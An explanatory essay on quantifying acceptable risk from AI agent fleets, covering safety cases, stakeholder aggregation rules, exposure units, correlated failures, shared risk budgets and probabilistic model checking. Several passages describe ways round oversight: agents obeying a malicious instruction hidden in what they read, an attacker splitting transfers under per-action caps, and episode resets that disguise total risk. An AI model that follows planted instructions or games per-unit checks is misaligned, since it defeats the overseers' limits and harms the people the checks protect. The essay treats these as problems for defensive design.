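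A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the technical measures, such as better isolation of test environments and tamper-proof records of what agents do, and notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. Neither report includes a limit on the probability of harm among the requirements.

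By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and extended safety reviews to every stage from research to public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Like "acceptably safe", "sufficient" doesn't specify a limit. Reviewers of a nuclear safety case can compare its result with a regulator's limit, but each of OpenAI's reviewers has to set a private one. Because any of them can veto a run, the most cautious reviewer's limit decides, and outsiders may never learn what it was.

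The regulation OpenAI wants probably wouldn't fill the gap either. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks for mandatory national safety requirements but describes them as "capability-based".

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would keep capability thresholds but derive them from a risk threshold. A company or regulator would first set this limit on harm, then build a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to the harm. It would set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without extra safeguards.

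Suppose the limit is a 10⁻⁴ chance per year that attackers use an AI model to black out a region. Analysts think 20 groups try to break in each year and one in ten successful break-ins causes a blackout. The model may then raise each group's chance of breaking in by at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, since 20 × 0.1 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴. The capability threshold is the level of hacking skill at which the model would give attackers that much help.

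The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, not determine them. Detecting a change of 1 in 20,000 would take tens of thousands of trial attacks, so the last step would rest on expert judgement. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, the same capability threshold would allow ten times the intended risk.

Even so, setting a risk limit first has advantages over choosing a capability threshold directly. It puts different dangers in the same units, so a company can notice if its cyber threshold permits far more expected deaths than its biological one. It also commits the company to a limit before it sees the estimate. But a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate different steps so that no one controls the final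 figure. They think companies should start experimenting now, but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

### Khlaaf and Myers West's objection

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a safety assessment can't determine how safe is safe enough until society has agreed how much risk to accept. Governments haven't reached that agreement for AI, so developers have set their own tolerances. Khlaaf and Myers West believe that developers use talk of an arms race with China to justify looser limits, especially for military systems, and that terms such as "safety case" then give those limits undeserved authority.

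Chauncey Starr, the engineer who compared voluntary and involuntary risks, thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring risk. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts also decide whether to accept the risk.

This account is somewhat generous to nuclear regulation, since engineers drafted the American safety goals and the industry pressed for looser ones. But the commissioners who set the figures were public officials who published their reasons, and the companies that would benefit from a looser limit did not make the final decision.

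In 2026 OpenAI paused training and asked for mandatory rules, which weakens the charge that developers only want to go faster. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, which suggests that competition does discourage caution, as Khlaaf and Myers West feared. Their main point still holds, because the company decided when to pause, what counted as enough evidence and when to resume.

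Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the acceptable level, arguing that AI systems fail differently from people. For the grid, this is a reason to require a better record than the control room's. One dispatcher's mistake usually stays in one area, but 1,000 copies of an AI system could make the same mistake on the same evening.

### Five limits and one specification

If the people affected are to have a say, somebody has to turn their different limits into one. Suppose that five stakeholders each state the highest yearly probability of a catastrophic blackout they would accept from the grid fleet:

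- the developer: 10⁻³
- the grid company: 10⁻⁴
- the regulator: 10⁻⁶
- a residents' group: 10⁻⁷
- the hospitals: 10⁻⁹

The table shows the result under four rules, and what happens if the developer or the hospitals exaggerate. The geometric mean averages the exponents.

| Rule | Honest answers | Developer claims 0.1 | Hospitals claim 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
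| Geometric mean | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Median | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Strictest wins | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The arithmetic mean is close to a fifth of the developer's figure, and the other four answers hardly affect it. Anyone who wants a looser limit can get one by naming a larger number. If the strictest limit applies, the hospitals can stop the fleet by naming one that no proof could meet. The geometric mean gives every answer some weight, but both sides can still gain by exaggerating.

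Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, because the median depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it. The developer's answer is already above the median of 10⁻⁶, so raising it changes nothing. The developer can move the median only by answering below 10⁻⁶, which would make the limit stricter when it wants a looser one. Similarly, the hospitals can move the median only by answering above 10⁻⁶, which would loosen a limit they want tightened. The regulator's answer is the median, so it has no reason to change it. This argument assumes that each stakeholder prefers results closer to its honest answer.

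The median can still be manipulated by changing who is invited. If the developer persuades the organisers to invite two allied companies that also answer 10⁻³, the median of the seven answers is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times looser. The choice of stakeholders can therefore matter more than their answers. The median also leaves the hospitals facing a risk 1,000 times higher than they said they would accept.

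### How much a minority may block

Under Dalrymple's programme, ARIA set aside £3.4 million in 2024 for research on the social side of safeguarded AI. It asked for ways to bargain over different risk tolerances and to find out which "societal risk curves" (frequency-consequence curves like Farmer's) people would accept. Members of one funded team have since co-written several papers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

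Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* which options a society should consent to, given which ones each person finds acceptable and how each person ranks them. One example is which dispatch actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. The simplest rule they study accepts an option if a fixed share of people approve of it.

Each of the five stakeholders approves any limit no looser than its own. Under this rule, the loosest limit that passes is 10⁻⁶, the median, if three must approve, and 10⁻⁹, the strictest, if all five must. Choosing between the median and strictest-wins rows of the table therefore means choosing how many stakeholders must approve. Dong and colleagues prove that rules of this kind are the only ones that evaluate each option independently of the others, treat all voters and equivalent options alike, and never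 reject an option because somebody has become more willing to accept it.

Counting approvals doesn't show whether objections are scattered or come from a united minority that would suffer most. So Dong and colleagues also study the Disapproval Veto Core, a rule that gives a group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 40 per cent of the voters can block an option if none of them approve of it and they all prefer more than 60 per cent of the other possibilities to it.

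Suppose three of the five stakeholders would now accept 10⁻³, while the residents and the hospitals keep their limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. The possible limits are the seven powers of ten from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. A simple majority would pass 10⁻³. Under the veto rule, the residents and hospitals can block 10⁻³, because they prefer six of the seven options to it, and 10⁻⁴, because they prefer five. They can't block 10⁻⁵, because they prefer only four, or 57 per cent. The limit becomes 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times stricter than the majority's choice but looser than the residents and hospitals wanted.

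However, the result depends on which options are listed. If the organisers add 10⁻¹ and 10⁻², the minority prefers only five of the nine options (56 per cent) to 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻⁴ now passes. A developer could weaken the minority's veto by adding limits that nobody would seriously propose.

The paper recommends a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option. This combines a majority requirement with protection for minorities. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets of political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. Rules that violated one of the paper's principles in theory also violated it in the data. The experiments suggest that the differences between the rules matter in practice, but the people in these datasets weren't voting on the probability of a disaster.

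Dong and colleagues also hold that an option some people reject shouldn't be chosen when everyone approves of another. All five stakeholders approve of 10⁻⁹, since a stricter limit has no downside for them in this example, so under this principle the strictest limit would win again. In practice, a limit of 10⁻⁹ might mean no fleet and more expensive electricity, and the developer and perhaps the residents would then object. It makes more sense to ask people about whole deployments, including their benefits and drawbacks, than about probabilities alone.

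### Searching for a deployment that everyone accepts

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, do this with yes-or-no questions. Their method looks for a mixture of options that every stakeholder accepts, such as sending 90 per cent of the work to a capable but riskier model and the rest to a dependable one. In their model each person privately scores every option and accepts a mixture if its average score reaches a personal minimum. Their worked example has three people and three options:

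| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to everyone, but everyone accepts a mixture of 25 per cent option 1, 60 per cent option 2 and 15 per cent option 3.

The algorithm has no access to the scores. It proposes a mixture and asks each person whether it is acceptable. When somebody refuses, it asks that person about each option alone, then about blends of an accepted option and a rejected one, until it finds the point where the answer changes. Because a mixture's score is a weighted average, a few of these points determine which mixtures the person would accept. The next proposal satisfies all the constraints found so far. If no mixture can satisfy them, this proves that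 the group can't agree on anything in the menu, and the engineers need to design a safer option.

In the worst case, the number of questions grows with the square of the number of people, so the method suits a panel better than an electorate. A randomised version needs fewer questions for large groups.

Unanimity also gives every participant a veto. If the hospitals cared only about harm, and the alternative to the fleet carried no risk, they would accept a fleet with a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶ on about one day in a thousand. The method produces real compromises only when the cautious stakeholders also benefit from the deployment.

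### Can people vote on one in a million?

A possible objection to all these procedures is that most voters can't picture a probability of 10⁻⁶. If they would give the same answer for 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸, a vote measures very little. Using the median reduces the effect of random mistakes, since extreme answers in both directions cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share, such as treating every tiny probability as zero.

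People can answer yes-or-no questions without naming a number, and Choo and colleagues suggest that they can judge a proposal against a familiar reference point, such as the current system. But their method assumes that people weigh probabilities consistently. Increasing its precision from one part in ten to one part in a million takes only about six times as many questions, yet the later questions require people to distinguish between mixtures that are almost identical, and the algorithm would treat a guess as an exact answer.

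Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) recognise in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that many of the people affected won't be experts. They recommend that people deliberate before stating their preferences, or that groups with technical knowledge, such as advocacy organisations and regulators, represent them. Their paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't test either approach. Using representatives would also recreate part of the problem that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, because experts would still choose the number, though not the developer's experts.

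The difficulty of picturing very small probabilities is a weaker reason to exclude the public than it seems, because regulators didn't reach their numbers by picturing them either. The NRC's commissioners judged reactors against everyday risks, and the probability was calculated from that comparison. A citizens' panel could make a similar judgement, deciding how much rarer blackouts must become before the control room hands over to the fleet, and whether some areas may become less safe so that others can become safer. Engineers would then calculate the limit and publish the steps so that anyone could challenge them.

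The organisers could also check whether a panel's answers are consistent by asking about the same risk in different units. A yearly risk of 10⁻⁶ is about 1 in 12,500 over an 80-year life, so a panel that accepts the first figure but rejects the second hasn't yet chosen a limit.

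## Choosing what the probability is counted per, and adding it up

A citizens' panel that settles on one in a million will probably mean one in a million per year, because people judge new risks against yearly death rates and the blackouts they remember. A verifier works in steps, because a world model advances one action at a time. Converting a yearly limit to a per-step limit requires dividing by the number of steps in a year and accounting for dependence between steps. Choosing the exposure unit is harder, because developers control how many actions, tasks and copies their system has, and most units allow more total risk as those numbers grow.

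### Six possible units

The table shows the threshold per unit that would keep the grid fleet to at most one catastrophe in a million years. In these calculations, an episode is one copy's work for a day, after which its memory resets, and a typical task, such as taking a power line out for repair and bringing it back, is assumed to need 40 actions.

| Exposure unit | Units in a fleet-year | Threshold per unit |
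|---|---|---|
| action | 87.6 million | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| hour of one copy's operation | 8.76 million | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| task | 2.19 million | 4.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| episode | 365,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| year of one copy's operation | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| year of the whole fleet | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

Counting per action suits a verifier and software that inspects each command before it takes effect. But an action has no fixed size. Raising a plant's output by 50 megawatts can be one command or 50 commands of one megawatt each, and a per-action threshold gives the second version 50 times the total risk allowance. Some harms also come from a combination of actions. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which deals with safety limits for fleets of AI agents, uses the term "session-level action risks" for actions that look reasonable alone but not in light of what came before. For example, one agent reads a sensitive file and another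 later pastes its contents into a chat window.

Counting the probability of harm per task makes it easy to compare the AI with the people who used to do the same job. It works badly when tasks differ a lot in size, because a company can lower its average by adding thousands of trivial tasks, such as reading a meter.

Episodes are the natural unit for testing, where each run starts afresh, but in operation the developer decides when an episode ends. Suppose restoring a region after a storm takes one copy a full day and carries a 1.35 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of catastrophe, five times the threshold in the table. If the developer clears the copy's memory four times during the day and lets it read back its own notes, the same work becomes five episodes, each with a 2.7 × 10⁻¹² chance. Each episode meets the threshold, but the total risk is the same. A specification could prevent this by treating runs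 that share notes, files or unfinished work as one episode.

An hourly rate suits dangers that build up steadily, such as wear in a pump. It is less suitable for an airliner, whose risk is concentrated around take-off and landing, or for a power grid whose risk peaks on winter evenings. If the limit applies to the average hour, an operator can meet it by keeping copies of the system running through quiet nights.

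A limit per copy-year is like the American limit on core damage, which applies to each reactor. It gives the owner of one copy a target, but ten times as many copies may cause ten times as many catastrophes. It is also unclear what counts as a copy when an AI can start helpers of its own.

The limit is best stated per fleet-year, because that is the only unit in the table for which the total permitted risk doesn't rise with activity. But a company could still register its copies as two fleets, or call each software version a new fleet, and claim a limit of one in a million for each. The specification therefore needs to define the fleet broadly, for instance as every copy of any version that dispatches power on that grid. Engineers can then convert the limit into whatever unit the proof needs.

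### From one step to thirty years

Let *p* be the hazard, the probability that harm happens in the next step if none has happened so far. The probability of getting through the first step safely is 1 − *p*. The probability of getting through the second, having survived the first, is also 1 − *p*, so the probability of surviving both is (1 − *p*)². After *n* steps the probability of survival is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is

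$$C = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

This calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because the hazard already takes the history into account. If the hazard varies but never exceeds *p*, the formula gives an upper limit on the cumulative risk.

Expanding the bracket gives *C* = *np* − *n*(*n* − 1)*p*²/2 + …, so *np* is a good approximation when *np* is small. It overestimates *C* by at most (*np*)²/2. When *np* is 0.01, the true cumulative risk is 0.00995. The approximation gets worse as *np* grows. The true risk is about 0.095 when *np* is 0.1, 0.63 when it is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3.

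Dividing the grid fleet's yearly limit equally among its actions is safe even if the actions are related in ways nobody understands. This is because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

British regulators derived aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for one failure on one aircraft, and it would be too loose for each copy in the grid fleet. If each copy had a 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a catastrophe in each hour, *np* would be 0.00876 a year, nearly 9,000 times the fleet's limit. The cumulative risk would be about 0.9 per cent in one year and 23 per cent over 30 years.

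Larger fleets already exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses most. Those agents work as many hours in one year as the grid fleet would in 30. At 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour, they would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe each year. They also made more than a billion decisions in August. At that pace, a limit of one in a million a year would allow each decision a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Research agents could cause harm in different ways from power dispatchers, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

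Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program that calculates 1 − *p* for a hazard *p* below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ gets exactly 1. It then reports a cumulative risk of zero for any number of steps. To avoid this, a verifier should add up the hazards directly or use exact arithmetic.

### Constant hazards and unlimited time

For any *p* above zero, (1 − *p*)ⁿ approaches zero as *n* grows, so any constant hazard makes harm nearly certain given enough time. At 10⁻⁹ per copy-hour, the chance that the grid fleet has caused a catastrophe passes 50 per cent after about 79 years and 95 per cent after about 340 years. At one in a million a year for the whole fleet, it passes those levels after about 690,000 years and 3 million years.

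For a power grid the second pair of dates hardly matters, since nobody will run the same fleet for that long. The result matters more for harms that people can never recover from, because a society that accepts a small constant risk of extinction every year eventually goes extinct. Proving the same small hazard at every step therefore can't give a specification a bound that covers all future time. Either the hazard has to fall fast enough that its total stays small, or the bound needs an end date.

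Building standards use the second option and publish the conversion. For ordinary homes and offices, the European figures in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* come to about 1.3 failures in a million over one year and 72 in a million over 50 years. The second figure is 56 times the first, slightly more than multiplying by 50 would give.

### Copies that fail together

The union bound still holds when failures are related, but it doesn't measure how large they are. Copies of an AI usually share the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. If one copy misreads an unusual weather forecast, the others will probably misread it too.

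Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a 10⁻⁹ chance per year of blacking out its own area, and part of that chance comes from a common cause that hits every copy at once.

| Share from a common cause | Chance of at least one blackout a year | Expected blackouts a year | Chance that all 1,000 areas black out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 per cent | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
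| all | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

Replacing 1,000 varied systems with 1,000 identical copies of one model lowers the chance of at least one blackout by a factor of 1,000. This would be an easy way to meet a specification that limits only that chance, even though the operator has exchanged many small accidents for one national one.

How bad the exchange is depends on the slope of the line relating severity to permitted frequency. If each local blackout kills 100 people, a common failure kills 100,000. The slope −1 line from the grid example allows a failure that severe at 10⁻⁹ a year, so even the fleet in the bottom row just meets it. The slope −2 line allows it at 10⁻¹² a year, and a fleet with only a 10 per cent common share exceeds that limit by a factor of 100. The true toll would probably exceed 100,000, since a blacked-out area normally gets help from neighbours who still have power.

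*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a general version of this point about banks and other firms whose AI agents share one underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. They prove that a shared model keeps expected shortfall per agent above a fixed floor, however large the fleet grows. If failures were unrelated, the loss per agent in a bad year would shrink towards the average as the fleet grew. The paper is preliminary and its parameters are illustrative, so it doesn't show how high the floor is for any real fleet.

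Using several different models would lower the floor, though probably by less than if their failures were independent, because developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. Using several models would also raise the chance of at least one accident. Many people would accept more frequent local blackouts to avoid a national one, but a specification can express that preference only if it sets a separate limit on large events.

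### Per demand, per hour, per launch

Other industries choose units according to how people use the equipment. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels", each with two limits. For equipment that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For equipment that acts more often or all the time, it limits the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The first three columns of the table follow the figures in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, and the last is the hourly limit multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year.

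| Level | Failure per demand | Dangerous failure per hour | Hourly limit over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.088 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00088 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000088 |

At one demand a year, the per-demand and hourly limits are almost the same, so that is a sensible place to switch between them. The more often equipment is used, the more failures a year the per-demand limit allows. An AI that dispatches power ten times an hour and fails once in 10,000 demands would meet level 4 per demand and fail almost nine times a year. The grid fleet therefore needs the hourly limit. Even at level 4 on that limit, 1,000 copies would have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one dangerous failure a year.

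Limits per demand suit an AI that acts only in emergencies, such as one that cuts off customers to save a collapsing grid, because its performance between emergencies is little evidence of how it will perform in one. The yearly risk is the number of emergencies per year multiplied by the chance of failure in each. This calculation works only if the AI doesn't cause the emergencies itself.

American space rules limit risk per launch. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, in the online federal regulations, allows a rocket to fly only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 10⁻⁴ and no individual's chance of becoming a casualty exceeds 10⁻⁶. The same limits apply separately to a spacecraft's return to Earth. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* put falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves under a single total, so the operator can't claim a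 separate allowance for each.

This unit suits an official who approves launches one at a time, but it doesn't limit the number of launches. In 2014 the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the same limit per mission and calculated that it would mean about one casualty worldwide in 50 years, which implies about 200 missions a year. The association also recommended a separate 10⁻⁴ limit for each rocket stage or spacecraft that returns from orbit, so a mission with more returning parts would be allowed more total risk.

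Since then the number of objects coming down has grown quickly. Pardini and Anselmo (2026) estimate that objects re-entering the atmosphere in 2024 together had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing at least one casualty on the ground, equal to the combined risk of 500 to 1,000 launches at the American limit. Uncontrolled re-entries had increased sevenfold since 2019. ClickOrlando's *FAA warning falling SpaceX satellites will soon pose fatal risk for earthlings* (2023) quotes an FAA forecast of 0.6 casualties a year by 2035 if large satellite networks grow as planned and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survives re-entry. SpaceX says its satellites burn up completely. According to the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, the research group behind the estimate said it was reviewing the data with the company.

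The forecast may be far too high, but the launch limit couldn't have prevented the problem. The limit for an orbital launch stops applying once the vehicle reaches orbit, so it doesn't cover the risk from a satellite that falls years later. An AI specification that limits risk per model release would have the same gap if copies of a model kept running after its release.

### Approving a fleet's purchases one at a time

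Most checks on AI agents look at one action at a time. Anthropic's monitor screens every action before it happens, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000. According to Mint, a second system reviews the records afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, and passes about 50 cases a week to humans.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, used a simulation to test whether checking each action separately keeps a whole fleet within its loss limit. Fifty agents buy supplies for one company, each for its own product line. No purchase may exceed $50,000, and each agent has a limit on how often it can buy. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 ticks. In a normal tick, each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of proposing a purchase. Then a price alert reaches all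 50 agents at once and raises that chance to 5 per cent for 50 ticks. The median purchase costs about $15,000, and the company can recover three-quarters of a purchase's value on average.

The alert produced an average of about 125 purchases, compared with about 24 in the rest of the day. Every purchase passed the individual checks, but the fleet's loss exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the limit, while the loss reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

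The factor of 48 mostly reflects the fact that *np* rises with *n*. The simulation kept the limit at $250,000 while the fleet grew, and the loss grew in proportion to the fleet, at a little under 5 per cent of the limit per agent. If the limit had grown with the fleet, the factor would have stayed at about 2.4. The result is still a useful warning, because companies do add agents without revisiting their limits, and no individual approval would have looked wrong.

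Mohammadi's alternative is a shared account, run by a program that the agents can't alter. Before each purchase, the program charges the account 52 per cent of the price. The unrecoverable loss exceeds that share only 5 per cent of the time. If the charge would take the total past $250,000, the program blocks the purchase. Losses stayed within the limit in every run, at every fleet size, and averaged about half of it. The drawback was that only 14 per cent of the extra purchases went through during the alert.

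A shared account works better than giving each agent an equal $5,000 share of the limit, because the agents don't all need to buy on an ordinary day. Equal shares would be simpler, but $5,000 wouldn't cover the $7,800 charge for one median purchase, so most agents could buy almost nothing even on quiet days.

The experiment also tested an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, each under the cap. The checks on individual transfers let the whole amount through. The account let through $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer, because it counted the money at risk, not the number of transfers. Spreading a theft over time worked better for the attacker. When the account reset at the end of each period, an attack paced over three periods got 72 per cent of its purchases through.

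An alternative that stops the fleet only after losses occur did worse. It ended slightly over the limit when losses were detected immediately and at 2.2 times the limit when they were detected 50 ticks late. Monitoring that reviews actions afterwards, as Anthropic's second system does, has the same weakness when an action can't be undone.

The account fails when its charges are wrong. If the price alert also made purchases harder to recover, so that the company got back a quarter of their value instead of three-quarters, the fleet exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs while the account still showed a safe balance. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the program detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five ticks, 39 per cent of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than never detecting the change. The shared account therefore solves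 the problem of adding up but not the problem of dependence, which arises here because one event changes every agent's losses together.

To find out whether real agents respond to events together, Mohammadi also examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. In one test, agents repeated the same tasks and tended to take the same irreversible actions, which is unsurprising because the task itself usually calls for them. The other test gives better evidence because its agents were doing different jobs when they came across the same malicious instruction, hidden in something they read. On average, 84 per cent of them took the same outside action. This suggests assuming a large common-cause share for a grid fleet that reads the same weather service and market prices, until somebody shows otherwise.

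Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic about any control that works while agents are running. They prove that monitoring and intervention can't change the probability that an irreversible event eventually happens, assuming that no review can intercept the irreversible action. Mohammadi's account intercepts it by refusing the purchase before the money leaves, so the two results don't conflict. Together they show how much depends on whether a gate can still refuse the irreversible step. A dispatch command passes through such a gate, but a copy that has already shut down a nuclear plant can't restart it in time for the evening peak.

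The same kind of account could hold probabilities instead of dollars. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes something close to this for a single agent, pricing each action in advance and subtracting the price from a reserve that covers everything the agent does. For the grid, the verifier would calculate an upper limit on how much each proposed command adds to the probability of a catastrophe, given what the other copies are doing. It would add up these limits over the year and block any command that would take the total past 10⁻⁶. The expected number of catastrophes is at most the average of that total, so the cumulative risk stays within 10⁻⁶ however the AI chooses or divides its commands.

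Unlike a buyer, a dispatcher can't just stop when its allowance runs out. If a stormy autumn used it up by October, the operator would have to hand the grid back to the human control room until January, and the specification would need to include the risk of that handover.

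## Writing a bound for a fixed period

A shared account of probability for the grid fleet works only if the verifier can calculate how likely a command is to lead to a catastrophe. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a precise language for stating limits on this probability over a fixed period, and an efficient way to check them.

### A formula for harm within T steps

Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994). It is a formal language for statements about systems that change at random from one step to the next. In PCTL, the basic harm bound is

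$$P_{\le\delta}\,[\,F^{\le T}\ \text{harm}\,]$$

Engineers attach the label "harm" to every state of the world model in which the harm event has happened. *F* means "at some point in the future", *T* is the horizon in steps, and δ is the harm threshold. The formula means that the probability of harm happening within the next *T* steps is at most δ.

For the grid fleet over one year, δ would be 10⁻⁶ and *T* would be 87,600, since each copy acts every six minutes. The formula has no symbol for the exposure unit, so the probability is per copy if the model covers one copy and for the whole fleet if it covers all 1,000. The formula can be true at one state and false at another, so the specification should require it at every state in which the operators may start the fleet.

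PCTL can express rules about order too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), gives the example of an agent that must authenticate itself before it reads data. With the operator *U*, for "until", a limit on breaking that rule is

$$P_{<0.01}\,[\,\neg\text{authenticated}\ U\ \text{access}\,]$$

This means that the chance of the agent reaching the data while still unauthenticated is below 1 in 100.

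Some rules contain their own deadline. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) checks a traffic rule under which a car must start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. It adds a countdown of 100 steps, each a tenth of a second, to the model's state. If the countdown runs out before the car moves, the model enters a violation state, and the rule becomes an ordinary limit on the probability of reaching that state.

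### Working backwards from the horizon

A program called a model checker can compute the probability in the formula. It starts at the horizon, where the probability of harm is 1 in a harm state and 0 everywhere else, and works back to the present. With one step left, the probability in each state is the average of those values over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. Repeating this averaging gives the values for two steps, three steps and so on.

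In the toy grid, if the AI always waits, then in each step a normal grid becomes strained with probability 0.01, and a strained grid recovers with probability 0.9, stays strained with probability 0.099 or blacks out with probability 0.001.

| Steps left | Blackout probability from normal | From strained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.001099 |
| 3 | 0.0000209 | 0.001118 |
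| 240 (a day) | 0.0026 | 0.0037 |
| 87,600 (a year) | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Each entry depends only on the row above it. The value for a normal grid with three steps left is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001099 = 0.0000209, which matches the sum over individual trajectories. Listing trajectories is infeasible over a day because their number multiplies with every step, whereas each step adds only one row to the table.

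The length of the period therefore rarely makes the bound hard to compute. If a model has a million states with ten possible successors each, a year of six-minute steps takes about 900 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do within a few hours. The number of states is much harder to manage. If each of the fleet's 1,000 areas can be normal, strained or blacked out, the whole grid has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. Engineers have to use the weak influence most areas have on one another, or merge states in a way that never understates the risk.

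The table assumed that the AI always waits. If its policy isn't fixed, the model checker tries every available action in every state and keeps the highest probability. On a strained grid with three steps left, waiting gives 0.001118 and cutting off the factories gives 0.00001, so the checker keeps 0.001118. The result is an upper bound for every possible policy, including that of an AI nobody understands. This bound is usually too pessimistic to be useful. The toy grid, for example, would fail a limit of 10⁻⁶ a day even though an AI that always cuts off the factories never causes a blackout. If the checker keeps the lowest probability instead, the result shows whether any safe policy exists.

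Once the engineers fix the AI's policy, the only open choices are those of its surroundings, such as what customers or attackers do, and the checker must take the worst case over them. The checker may pick a different worst case at each step, which makes the bound hold even against an attacker who waits for the best moment.

### Bounds in clock time

A model with six-minute steps does not represent what happens between steps. A continuous-time model instead gives each change of state a rate per hour. The harm bound keeps the same form, with *T* in hours, and can be written in continuous stochastic logic.

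The usual calculation uses an imaginary clock that ticks at random times, on average at least as often as the fastest-changing state changes. The checker uses the backward method to find the probability of harm for each possible number of ticks, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that number of ticks. If the toy grid ticked ten times an hour on average instead of exactly every six minutes, the probability of a blackout within 18 minutes of a normal start would be about 2.2 in 100,000, compared with 2.1 in 100,000 for three fixed steps.

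The gap is small here, but a fixed step can hide a more serious event. A voltage collapse can spread in seconds, and if operators restored power quickly, records taken every six minutes might show a normal grid before and after. Each record's harm label therefore has to cover everything since the previous record, not just the grid's condition when the record was taken.

### Probabilistic shields

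A shield uses the same calculation while the AI is running. Before each action, it looks up the probability that the action leads to harm within the next *T* steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Jansen and colleagues used the term "shield" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Dalrymple lists shielding among the methods that ARIA's programme might use in training, because an AI learns faster if it never tries actions that the verifier would reject.

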